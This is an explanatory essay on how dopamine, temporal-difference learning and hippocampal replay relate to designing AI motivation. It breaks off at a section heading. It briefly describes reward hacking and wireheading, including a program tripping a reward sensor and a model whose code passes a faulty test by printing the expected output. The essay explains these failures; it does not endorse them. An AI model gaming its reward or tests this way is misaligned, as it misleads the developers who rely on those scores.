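# Neuroscience of memory, learning and reward as a model for AI motivation

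## Learning, memory and reward in brains and machines

Animals learn from reward. A rat that finds food behind a door tends to go back to that door. Neuroscientists have spent decades working out which circuits produce this learning, how the brain stores the result, and how a few innate drives, such as hunger and thirst, continue to influence a brain that learns most of what it knows. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), deals with the same problem in programs that act, receive a score and adjust themselves to score higher. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1940s. Some researchers now propose using ideas from neuroscience to design an AI system's motivation, including which outcomes a designer should reward, which experiences the system should keep, and how its aims could stay stable while it continues to learn.

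### A rat in a two-arm maze

A hungry rat starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, walks up the stem to the junction and turns left or right. The experimenter puts a food pellet in the left arm on four trips out of five, at random, and in the right arm on one trip out of five. The rat doesn't know this at the start, but after a few dozen trips it mostly turns left.

*Reward* is a number, or a signal in the brain, that indicates how good the learner's last outcome was, such as 1 for a pellet and 0 for an empty cup. The *reward function* is the rule that computes this number from the state of the world, the body or the learner itself. In the maze, this rule is roughly "1 for a pellet, otherwise 0", though a real rat's reward function also depends on how full the rat is, since the same pellet is worth less after a large meal. The *policy* is the rule by which the rat picks an action in each situation,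 for example "at the junction, turn left nine times in ten".

*Value* is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation. A rat halfway down the left arm has eaten nothing yet, but its situation is worth about 0.8 pellets. A situation has a value only relative to a policy, because the reward still to come depends on what the learner does next. At the junction, the value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 pellets if the rat follows the nine-in-ten policy, compared with 0.5 if it chooses by coin flip.

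The *critic* is the part of the learner that estimates value, and it is useful because it can evaluate a situation before the reward arrives. If the rat turns right by mistake, the estimate drops from 0.74 to 0.2 at the turn, several seconds before the rat reaches the cup. The *reward prediction error* is the reward obtained or newly expected minus the reward previously expected. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error.

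A program can run the same loop in a few lines:

```
value = {left: 0, right: 0}
repeat for every trip:
    arm    = the higher-valued arm, nine times in ten    (policy)
    reward = 1 if the cup held food, else 0              (reward function)
    value[arm] = value[arm] + 0.2 * (reward - value[arm])   (critic)
```

The factor 0.2 sets how far a single trip moves the estimate. If the first three trips to the left all turn up food, the estimate for the left arm climbs from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. Over hundreds of trips, the estimates hover around 0.8 for the left arm and 0.2 for the right, so the program goes left nine times in ten. Without the one trip in ten to the other arm, it would never detect that the experimenter had swapped the food over.

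Only one line of this program concerns food. If that line is rewritten to give a reward of 1 for every visit to the right arm, the same program, with the same starting estimates and update, ends up going right. A subtler problem arises if the line reads a sensor in the cup and some action trips the sensor without any food. A program that finds this action scores as well as one that fetches pellets. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In *wireheading*, which is more extreme, the learner takes control of or stimulates the reward signal itself, as a rat would if it could press a lever that sent current into its own reward circuits.

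### Which parts of the brain do what

In the rat, several structures share these jobs. The cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, builds a model of the world, including what the junction looks like, where the walls are and which events tend to follow others. A popular view among neuroscientists, which Asterisk calls "cortical uniformity", is that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, and that what each patch does depends mostly on experience. The hippocampus, a curled structure beneath the cortex, records particular episodes and the layout of places. The striatum, deep in the forebrain, takes input from most of the cortex and helps select actions and learn which ones lead to reward. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to the striatum and release dopamine there, which affects how strongly its connections change.

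A maze can show the difference between the hippocampus and the striatum. A rat can learn either "the food is near the window" or "turn left", and both work equally well until someone turns the maze around. A rat that learned the place then turns right and reaches the window, while a rat that learned the turn still goes left and finds nothing. Place learning relies more on the hippocampus, and the turning habit relies more on the striatum. People have a similar division. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) contrast a relatively conscious, declarative system in the hippocampus with a non-conscious, procedural one in the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, and argue that expertise draws on both.

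Three other parts matter more for what the rat wants than for how it finds its way. The amygdala, a cluster of cells in front of the hippocampus, links cues to danger or food. After a few pairings of a tone with a shock, the rat freezes at the tone alone. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, monitors energy stores, salt and temperature, and drives eating, drinking, mating and attack. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, swallowing and reflexes. Much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is innate. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, groups the two as the "steering subsystem", the source of the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns.

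These assignments are rough. Most regions do several jobs, and nobody has found a piece of tissue that corresponds neatly to the word "policy".

### How a memory becomes lasting

A rat that learns that the left arm of a maze leads to a reward gains little if it forgets this by morning. *Consolidation* is the process that makes a new, fragile memory last. Neuroscientists use the word for two different processes.

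Synaptic consolidation takes minutes to hours and happens at the synapses, the connections between neurons. A burst of activity briefly strengthens a synapse, but to keep the change, the cell has to make new proteins and rebuild the connection. A rat given a drug that blocks protein synthesis right after training typically still remembers the training an hour later but has forgotten it by the next day. The same drug has much less effect when given many hours after training.

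In systems consolidation, a memory that at first depends on the hippocampus comes to depend more on the cortex over days to years. The classic evidence comes from people with damage to both hippocampi, who form almost no new lasting memories of events but often keep memories from decades earlier. Researchers still dispute how complete this shift is, especially for vivid personal memories. Sleep seems to matter for it. Fellous and colleagues describe human memories as updated and consolidated daily during sleep, with little interference with older ones.

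Training an artificial neural network on one task and then another tends to overwrite what it learned from the first, a problem engineers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Consolidation at synapses suggests making the important connections harder to change, while consolidation across brain regions suggests storing old experience and feeding it back in during later training.

### Architecture, learning rule and objective

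In 2019 Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists describe a brain circuit the way engineers describe a neural network, by its architecture, learning rule and objective. The architecture is the set of units and the way they connect. The learning rule determines how experience changes the connections. The objective is the quantity those changes tend to improve. In the maze program, the architecture is a table with two entries, the learning rule is the update in the last line, and the objective is the reward collected.

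*Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) had already hypothesised that brains have objectives in this sense. It proposed that the brain optimises many cost functions, which are quantities to be minimised, and that these differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. Such a system is much more complex than a single number for whether the animal received a pellet.

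The objective matters most in determining what a system ends up pursuing. Replacing the maze program's table with a large neural network, or changing the 0.2 to 0.05, will make it learn faster or slower and perhaps cope with bigger mazes, but it will still end up at the food. If the reward line changes, it ends up somewhere else. The Asterisk essay applies the same reasoning to animals. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, although the parts of the brain that do the learning are built in largely the same way, and the essay attributes the difference to innate training signals. This is loose evidence, because squirrels also differ from humans in their bodies, their senses and where they live. The essay adds that engineers have substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, while the choice of training signal "remains deeply underexplored".

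The objective doesn't fully determine what the rat learns, though. Suppose a lamp always hangs over the arm with the food. "Go to the lamp" and "go to the food" then earn the same reward, and nobody can tell which one the rat has learned until someone moves the lamp. Which one it learns depends on its senses, its earlier experience and the trips it happened to make. For reasons like this, some researchers count the training data as a fourth dimension of design.

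Researchers cannot simply infer the brain's objectives from recordings of its activity. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of mind, cites a large comparison of models in which networks with qualitatively different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A good match between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence that they share an objective.

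### How a language model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out as a neural network with random weights, the adjustable strengths of its connections. In *pretraining*, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. This stage uses no reward. The model is then good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant, so developers train it further with reward. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction becomes the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can provide the reward by checking the result or running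 tests. In terms of the maze example, the policy is the model itself, which picks each next word given the text so far, and one scored answer is one trip through the maze. Some training methods add a critic, while others instead compare several answers to the same question.

After that the weights normally stay fixed. Fellous and colleagues count only two timescales in a language model, a long, expensive pretraining and then fast use, whereas biological learning runs from seconds (getting used to a smell) through years to the millennia of evolution. They don't count training by reward as a separate stage, but the contrast with animals holds. A rat is still learning on its five-hundredth trip, while a deployed language model can draw on the text in its context but its weights don't change during the conversation.

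This affects which findings about brains could apply to AI. Findings about how rewards shape a learner have an obvious use in the reward stage of training. But wants that rise and fall during the day, as hunger does, have no obvious counterpart in a system with fixed weights and no body, so an engineer would have to add something to the system before using findings about them.

### Borrowing, the bitter lesson and a second look

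Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) trace the major leaps in AI back to neuroscience in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research roadmap with the same title as the workshop report by Fellous and colleagues. McCulloch and Pitts modelled the neuron as a logical gate, and Rosenblatt turned that model into a machine that could learn, the perceptron. Hubel and Wiesel mapped the layered organisation of the visual cortex, which Fukushima and later LeCun used as the basis for convolutional networks, a standard tool for recognising images. AI researchers later drew on the neuroscience of memory and reward as well. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system was partly modelled on hippocampal replay and dopamine-based learning, and Asterisk describes it as perhaps the peak of optimism about the brain as a model for AI.

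In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He observed that most researchers had worked as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. According to Asterisk, many in AI had accepted this lesson by around 2020 and applied it to details copied from the brain as well. Language models based on the transformer, a network design from 2017, kept improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data.

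Writers disagree about how much the transformer owes to the brain. Zador and colleagues count its attention mechanism, which weighs some parts of the input more heavily than others, as another idea borrowed from neuroscience, because the cortex also allocates its processing selectively. Asterisk describes the transformer as an architecture that owes little to the brain. The second view seems closer to the truth. Engineers developed convolutional networks by building on a particular finding about the visual cortex, whereas attention shares only a general principle with the brain, and a principle as broad as "spend effort where it's needed" need not have come from neuroscience.

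Sutton's bitter lesson is about which methods perform best. More computation helps a system get more reward, but it doesn't determine what the reward function should reward. Someone can accept the lesson in full and still think that studying the brain can help us decide what to reward. A critic could reply that a hand-designed reward function, with separate terms for hunger and curiosity, is the kind of built-in human knowledge that tends to lose, and that it would be better to learn the reward from large amounts of data, roughly as human-feedback training already does. That reply works only if the data contain what the designers care about, which more computation can't guarantee.

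Interest in the brain picked up again in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. In the resulting roadmap, Zador and colleagues argue that scaling alone is unlikely to close three gaps in current AI: poor interaction with the physical world, limited and brittle learning, and heavy use of energy and data. Almost all of this concerns capability. Motivation appears mainly in a passage on emotions, which they treat partly as feedback that drives learning. In their example, a presenter corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids the mistake next time, whereas a language model apologises gracefully but can't use the emotional consequences of its error to improve. That is fair for a model in use, but during training a low score for a wrong answer already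 serves part of the same function as embarrassment.

*Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026), a citation analysis by Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, is the most recent attempt to measure how much the two fields draw on each other. Duarte finds a connection that is "real and gaining momentum" but narrow. Neuroscience mostly borrows tools from AI, such as software for analysing data. Much of what AI borrows from neuroscience is classical concepts, so AI researchers seem to be drawing largely on old neuroscience. Duarte also holds that the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

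Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page disagree. One argues that citations may understate the influence, which can also be traced through the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other points to the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by the brain. The first objection has some merit. An engineer who stores a program's past experience and trains on it again will usually cite the machine-learning paper that introduced the technique, so the link to research on rats is lost after one citation. But citations can also overstate the influence, as when an author mentions the brain in an introduction but would have built the same thing without it.

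Citation counts can't separate these cases, so each proposed borrowing from neuroscience needs its own check. The questions are what researchers measured in brains and in which animals, whether engineers built something or only proposed it, and whether the finding bears on how to learn or on what to want. Convolutional networks are an easy case. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex, and engineers built working networks on the same plan. The borrowing was only about how to learn, since the same kind of network can sort tumours or cat pictures. Dopamine is a harder case because the brain signal has a close match in an algorithm, but the algorithm works for any reward.

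## Dopamine and the reward prediction error

The program in the maze got its pellet right after its choice, but in most tasks many steps separate an action from its reward. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, is an algorithm that trains the critic in such tasks. Dopamine neurons seem to match its error signal.

### The temporal-difference rule

Each time the learner moves from one situation to the next, it computes an error and uses it to correct the value of the situation it has just left:

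```
error  = r + γ * V(next) - V(now)
V(now) = V(now) + α * error
```

Here r is the reward on this step, V(now) is the value of the situation the learner is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a pellet one step further away is worth 0.9 pellets, and a pellet two steps further away is worth 0.81. The learning rate α (alpha) was 0.2 in the maze program.

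*Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) explains that the learner only predicts the immediate reward plus its own next prediction, so it never has to add up all the reward still to come. A moment later it knows a little more, and it adjusts the old prediction towards the new one.

Suppose a thirsty monkey sees a light, waits a moment and then gets a squirt of juice worth 1. The model has two situations, "light" and "wait", and both start with a value of 0. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the period before it stays at 0.

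On the first trial the monkey expects nothing. The error at the juice is 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of "wait" to 0.5. On the second trial an error occurs before the juice arrives, because the monkey moves from "light", worth 0, to "wait", worth 0.5. This error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 raises the value of "light" to 0.225. When the juice arrives, the error is only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial the light itself produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20.

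| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice withheld after training | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

As the monkey learns, the error moves from the juice to the wait and then to the light. Once the monkey fully expects the juice, the juice causes no error. If the experimenter then withholds it, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of "wait" drops back to 0.5.

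### The monkey recordings

In the 1980s and 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys that were learning to expect juice. In a 1997 paper in *Science*, he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the recordings with TD learning. Zhu (2026) summarises the pattern in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Before learning, an unpredicted reward set off a brief burst of firing. After learning, the burst came at the cue instead of at the reward. When an expected reward failed to arrive, firing dipped below its usual rate. These three cases are the first row and the last two rows of the table.

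Computer scientists developed TD learning in the late 1980s, drawing partly on psychologists' older rules describing conditioning in animals. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson recount that in the mid-1990s, researchers who knew both fields noticed that the algorithm matched the activity of dopamine neurons. Because nobody designed TD learning to fit recordings of these neurons, the match counts for more than if the algorithm had been built for that purpose.

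Later experiments checked the numbers more closely. In a task with several steps, where the chance of reward rose towards the end, monkey dopamine neurons followed the difference between the summed future rewards and their prediction. The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* called this the most complete match with the TD model up to then. The pattern in the middle column of the table took longer to confirm. If the brain works through the delay moment by moment, a bump of dopamine should travel backwards from the reward to the cue during learning, but for years researchers mostly saw the burst at the reward fade while the burst at the cue grew. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported this gradual shift in mice. Medical Xpress (2022) quotes them describing it as a "long-sought link" between dopamine and the TD algorithm.

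### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The standard rule learns only the average reward. Suppose a cue precedes either 10 drops of juice or none, with equal odds. A learner that weighs good and bad surprises equally settles on an estimate of 5 drops. A learner that adjusts its estimate nine times as strongly after a good surprise as after a bad one settles on 9, because a good surprise of 1 drop, weighted nine times, balances a bad surprise of 9 drops. With the weights reversed, it settles on 1. In this example, the estimate is 10 × α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), where α⁺ and α⁻ are the learning rates for good and bad surprises.

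If another cue always precedes exactly 5 drops, all three learners settle on 5. The average is the same for both cues, but the spread among the learners' predictions shows that the first cue's reward varies. This method, called *distributional reinforcement learning*, captures the whole range of possible rewards by keeping many predictions with different degrees of optimism. Machine-learning researchers had it working in 2017. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) write in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* that it can improve the performance of deep learning systems by a factor of two or more. In their own tests on 57 Atari games, the program used 200 value predictors.

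When the three learners receive 5 drops after the gambling cue, the pessimist registers an error of +4, the neutral learner 0 and the optimist −4. If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should make some of them fire faster and others slow down.

Most of the team worked at DeepMind, and they tested this on existing recordings. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), the company's neuroscience group approached Clara Starkweather, a graduate student in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, about data she had collected in mice. In one of the two tasks the team analysed, mice received a cue and then one of seven volumes of liquid, chosen at random and ranging from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each neuron, the team looked for the reversal point, the volume at which its response changed from a dip to a burst. Under the standard theory, every neuron should reverse at about the average.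 But some neurons reversed between the two smallest volumes and others between the two largest. At 5 microlitres, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below it.

The other task used three odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50% odour, with a response closer to the one for the 90% odour than to the one for the 10% odour. Nine responded pessimistically, with a response closer to the one for the 10% odour. Chance would have produced about three such neurons in total. The neurons that amplified good surprises also had higher reversal points, as the theory requires. The team could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the firing rates.

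Noise is unlikely to explain the differences in reversal points between neurons. Reversal points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58), and the neurons differed even within a single mouse, where 6 of 16 fired above baseline in response to 5 microlitres and another 5 fired below it. But most of the mice had too few recorded neurons for a separate analysis. The team also excluded the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when the neurons responded positively to every volume, so the result concerns a later part of the response.

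Other laboratories have since looked for distributional coding elsewhere in the brain. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) varied the average and the spread of rewards independently and found that neurons in the mouse striatum encoded both. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine inputs, the code for the spread became disorganised but the code for the average survived. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the distributional code depends on dopamine. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in single neurons in the primate cortex.

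The Atari scores had already shown that distributional learning works, and a similar mechanism in mice is little evidence of whether it will work in some other artificial system. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson therefore seem to go too far in concluding that the discovery "validates" distributional learning for AI because the brain already uses it.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted neurons

A single discount factor combines a reward's size and delay into one value. With γ = 0.5 per second, 1 drop after one second and 4 drops after three seconds are both worth 0.5. A second learner with γ = 0.9 values them at 0.9 and about 2.9. The ratio between the two learners' estimates grows by a factor of 1.8 for every second of delay, so the delay can be calculated from the ratio, and then the size from either estimate. With enough different discount factors, the same calculation can recover a schedule of future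 rewards.

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine neurons in mice differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. They trained eight mice with four odours that signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, and analysed 50 dopamine neurons. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response fell slowly as the delay increased. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, water 9.375 seconds away keeps less than half a percent of its value, compared with about 9% at 0.77, one standard deviation higher. The researchers could reconstruct from the combined responses when the mouse expected its water. At every delay except the shortest, this worked better than assuming a single discount factor.

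They also recorded 43 of the neurons in a second task, in which the mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. A neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in the other (0.45), so the factor seems to be partly a property of the cell. However, the discount factors didn't correlate with how early the mice started licking, so it's unclear how the brain combines these neurons' signals to make a decision about waiting.

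A mixture of discount factors might explain why people and animals discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, a pattern no single γ can produce. Averaging a learner with a γ of 0.5 and one with a γ of 0.9 does produce it, with value falling 30% in the first second but only about 10% in the eleventh. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already built a model agent on this principle. In the mouse recordings, most individual neurons followed a simple exponential more closely than the steep-then-gentle pattern, as they should if the pattern comes from averaging.

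*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), published in the same issue of Nature, combines the size and timing of rewards. Its algorithm, which Sousa (2024) had set out in her doctoral thesis, learns which sizes go with which delays. One cue might promise either a small reward soon or a large one late, while another promises either a large one soon or a small one late. Separate records of sizes and delays would look identical for the two cues, and only a joint record would tell them apart. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where most of the team worked, dopamine neurons as a population encode a joint map of reward size and delay. The recordings are sparse, however, as the paper's supplement lists only 43 identified neurons from six mice, 29 of them from two animals.

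Delays of a few seconds are also far shorter than the hours an animal may spend looking for food. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, these horizons are longer in the ventral striatum and get shorter towards the dorsolateral striatum.

### Learning backwards from the reward

All these findings extend TD learning, but Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that the theory itself is wrong. In their account, when something meaningful happens, such as a reward, an animal looks back through memory for whatever tends to come before it, rather than predicting forwards from the cue.

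How reliably a reward follows a cue can differ from how reliably the cue precedes the reward. Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and gets a drop of sugar water each time, but also gets 100 drops with no tone. Sugar water always follows the tone, but the tone precedes only half the drops. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine signals whether an event's cause is worth finding. Their algorithm estimates how much more often a cue precedes the reward than expected by chance, then uses Bayes' rule to convert this into a forward prediction, from cue to reward.

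Eleven tests in mice used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about one every 12 seconds. Under TD learning, the dopamine response should start high, because the first drops are the most surprising, and decline a little as the mouse learns that sugar comes in this place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need to learn that sugar was good.

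Several other results were awkward for TD learning too:

- The dopamine response to a cue appeared long before the mice began licking in anticipation, although in TD models the same value estimate drives both.
- When the delay between cue and sugar went from 3 to 9 seconds for good, the mice adjusted their licking but the response to the cue hardly changed.
- After the experimenters stopped giving sugar altogether, the cue still set off dopamine well after the mice had stopped licking.
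- When a second cue happened to sound while the mouse was still waiting for the first one's reward, dopamine rose slightly. A TD model that restarts its clock at each cue predicts a dip.

The unchanged response to a longer delay is hard to reconcile with Masset and colleagues' finding that neurons responded less, on average, to odours that signalled longer delays. But the designs differ. Masset's mice experienced four delays in the same task, while Jeong's had one delay that changed permanently to a longer one, which was still short compared with the time between trials.

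A defender of TD learning can answer some of this by changing which situations the model includes. If free juice is added between trials in the worked example, the value of the period before the light rises, say from 0 to 0.5. All else being equal, the error at the light then falls from 0.81 to 0.31, even though juice still always follows the light. Jeong and colleagues themselves note that TD learning predicts no drop here only if the model covers just the period from cue to reward. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, ran a more selective test in rats, pairing two cues with two different foods and then also giving one of the foods without any cue. The rats approached less for the cue whose food now came free, and dopamine was sensitive to this specific change. A single general value for "being in this box"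 can't easily explain an effect limited to one cue.

This kind of defence makes TD learning hard to refute, because a modeller who can choose the situations after seeing the data can fit many different results. The travelling bump of dopamine is more useful evidence, because Jeong's model doesn't divide the delay into moments and so gives no reason to expect it.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* tests whether the brain's wiring itself computes the TD error. Dopamine release strengthened the responses of certain striatal neurons to sensory stimuli that came just before it. When the researchers stimulated those striatal neurons, the dopamine neurons responded roughly to the change in striatal activity, as γV(next) − V(now) requires. The formula also predicts a negative error when value holds steady. If γ is 0.9, a steady value of 1 gives an error of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1,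 and a steady value of 2 gives −0.2. During long, steady stimulation, the dopamine neurons settled below baseline, and further below with faster stimulation. This is strong evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error. It doesn't explain why the responses of Jeong's mice grew, since the output also depends on which signals reach the circuit.

### Errors that aren't about reward

Other experiments suggest that dopamine helps animals learn things besides value. In Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, the cue came after the reward. An animal can learn from such a cue both that this kind of food is around and that no more of it is coming just now. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue, both associations disappeared. Because the associations were tied to a particular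 food, a single number for "better or worse than expected" seems insufficient to explain how animals learn them. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal.

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) reports a different kind of error in mice that had to move left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, tracked how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. If a mouse had a 0.6 tendency to go left at a certain sound and went left, the error would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whether or not it got a reward. This error builds habits by strengthening whatever the animal keeps doing. It couldn't teach the mice the task alone, because it strengthens wrong choices as well as right ones, so the ordinary reward error has to get the right action started.

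Dopamine may encode more than one thing. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues found separate sets of dopamine cells that represented sounds, movements and rewards in different ways and sent signals to different parts of the brain. Some dopamine neurons also respond to novelty. The reward prediction error plausibly describes an important part of the dopamine system, and averaging over the rest may have made the system look more uniform than it is.

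### Dopamine that ramps up

Dopamine often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it already expects. On a simple reading of TD learning, this shouldn't happen, because a well-trained animal halfway to the goal has learned nothing new. Some researchers took this climb as a sign that dopamine encodes value rather than prediction error, since value does rise on the way to a reward.

Masset and colleagues show how prediction errors could ramp as well. If value grows by a fixed proportion at each step, from 0.512 to 0.64, 0.8 and 1, a neuron with γ = 0.8 shows no error, because 0.8 × 0.64 is exactly 0.512 and the same holds at the other steps. A neuron with γ = 0.9 shows errors that ramp up from 0.064 to 0.08 and 0.1, while one with γ = 0.7 ramps down, with negative errors of the same size. In the virtual corridor, 53 of 90 neurons ramped up significantly and 32 ramped down, which would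 be hard to explain if dopamine signalled pure value. The calculation assumes some shared value estimate, because the errors would vanish if each neuron had an entirely separate estimate and learned it perfectly.

A computational model published in eLife in 2026 produces dopamine ramps from two learning systems with different speeds. As Gazeta.ru describes it, a slow system associated with the basal ganglia gradually stores the value of each situation, while a fast one in the frontal cortex builds a map and can infer that the reward is near. The prediction error is the difference between the fast system's prediction of what lies ahead and the slow system's stored value. This difference grows as the goal gets closer, so dopamine rises. After long training the stored values catch up, so the ramp flattens. The model also reproduces how changing a reward immediately alters the dopamine signal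 on every path to the goal, whereas a slow learner would have to travel each path again.

The two explanations are compatible, since a brain could have both varied discount factors and two learning systems. Under either explanation, the ramps do not clearly refute TD learning. A full account also has to explain why, in conditioning experiments, ramps appear only when the pause between trials is short compared with the trial.

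### What an engineer can take from dopamine

Engineers had versions of TD learning, distributional learning and multiple discount factors before anyone found them in neurons, but the mouse data can still help them choose between designs. To adjust how far ahead it looks, a program could, for example, learn one best discount factor, switch discount factors between situations, or run many fixed ones in parallel and combine them as needed. Masset and colleagues think their results favour the last method, because a neuron's discount factor partly carried over between tasks.

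An engineer can't learn what to reward from these findings, because the rule works the same way whatever r stands for, as in the maze program. In the monkey, other parts of the brain have already determined that juice is a reward. The dispute over what dopamine encodes doesn't change this, because Jeong's rival algorithm also starts with events that are "innately meaningful" and then looks for their causes. In songbirds, dopamine neurons even respond to mistakes in the bird's own song, without any food or drink.

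Discounting and optimism affect what a system pursues in a limited sense, by changing its patience and its attitude to risk. Offered 1 drop now or 3 drops in five steps, an agent with γ = 0.5 takes the single drop, because it values the later offer at about 0.09. An agent with γ = 0.95 waits, because it values the later offer at about 2.3. An agent that acts on pessimistic estimates will avoid gambles that an optimistic one accepts. A designer who wants a cautious system could use these settings, but the recordings show only that a range of them exists in mice, not which setting is desirable.

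Zhu argues that a brain measurement can help identify how someone decides, but that no measurement can determine the standard for judging whether they are better off. Zhu extends this argument to artificial agents trained on human feedback, whose internal reward signals do not measure anyone's welfare.

When developers train a language model with reward, the score often arrives only after the whole answer. A critic that learns by TD can estimate partway through whether the answer is likely to score well, but it learns just as efficiently from a bad reward. If a faulty test gives full marks to a program that merely prints the expected output, the prediction error moves back from the score to the first step of the cheat, just as it moved from the juice to the light.

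## Hippocampal replay, sleep and what an agent rehearses

In the examples so far, a learner corrects its estimate once, when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. An animal can keep learning from an experience after it has ended, because its hippocampus repeats some of the same neural activity during rest and sleep. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, and engineers use the same word when a program trains again on its own stored experience. Which experiences a learner replays affects what it becomes good at. Some researchers think reward guides this selection in the brain.

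### Cells that fire together again in sleep

A *place cell* is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mostly when the animal is in a particular spot. Two place cells with neighbouring spots fire at nearly the same time as a rat runs past. Wilson and McNaughton (1994), in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*, tested whether such pairs would also fire together when the rat later slept. They recorded 50 to 100 cells at once in each of three rats while the rat slept for about 20 minutes, ran for food for about as long, and then slept for another 20 minutes.

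For each pair, they measured how often the two cells fired within 100 milliseconds of each other. Cells whose preferred spots lay less than 16 centimetres apart fired together more often in the sleep after the run than in the sleep before it. Pairs that had been active in different places showed no increase, even though their average firing rates were the same. So the sleeping hippocampus seems to retain which places go together, not just which cells were recently active. The effect faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes, so roughly a third of it remained after that time. This estimate is rough because it comes from fitting a curve to three points per rat.

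The pairs fired together most strongly during *ripples*, bursts typically shorter than a tenth of a second in which many hippocampal cells fire at once. Wilson and McNaughton proposed that the hippocampus plays back stored patterns during ripples and so gradually transfers them to the cortex. Their recordings fit this idea but don't test it, because the two researchers didn't measure the rats' memory. Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009) provided more direct evidence by using electrical stimulation to disrupt ripples in rats after each training session. These rats learned a maze more slowly.

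### A fast store and a slow learner

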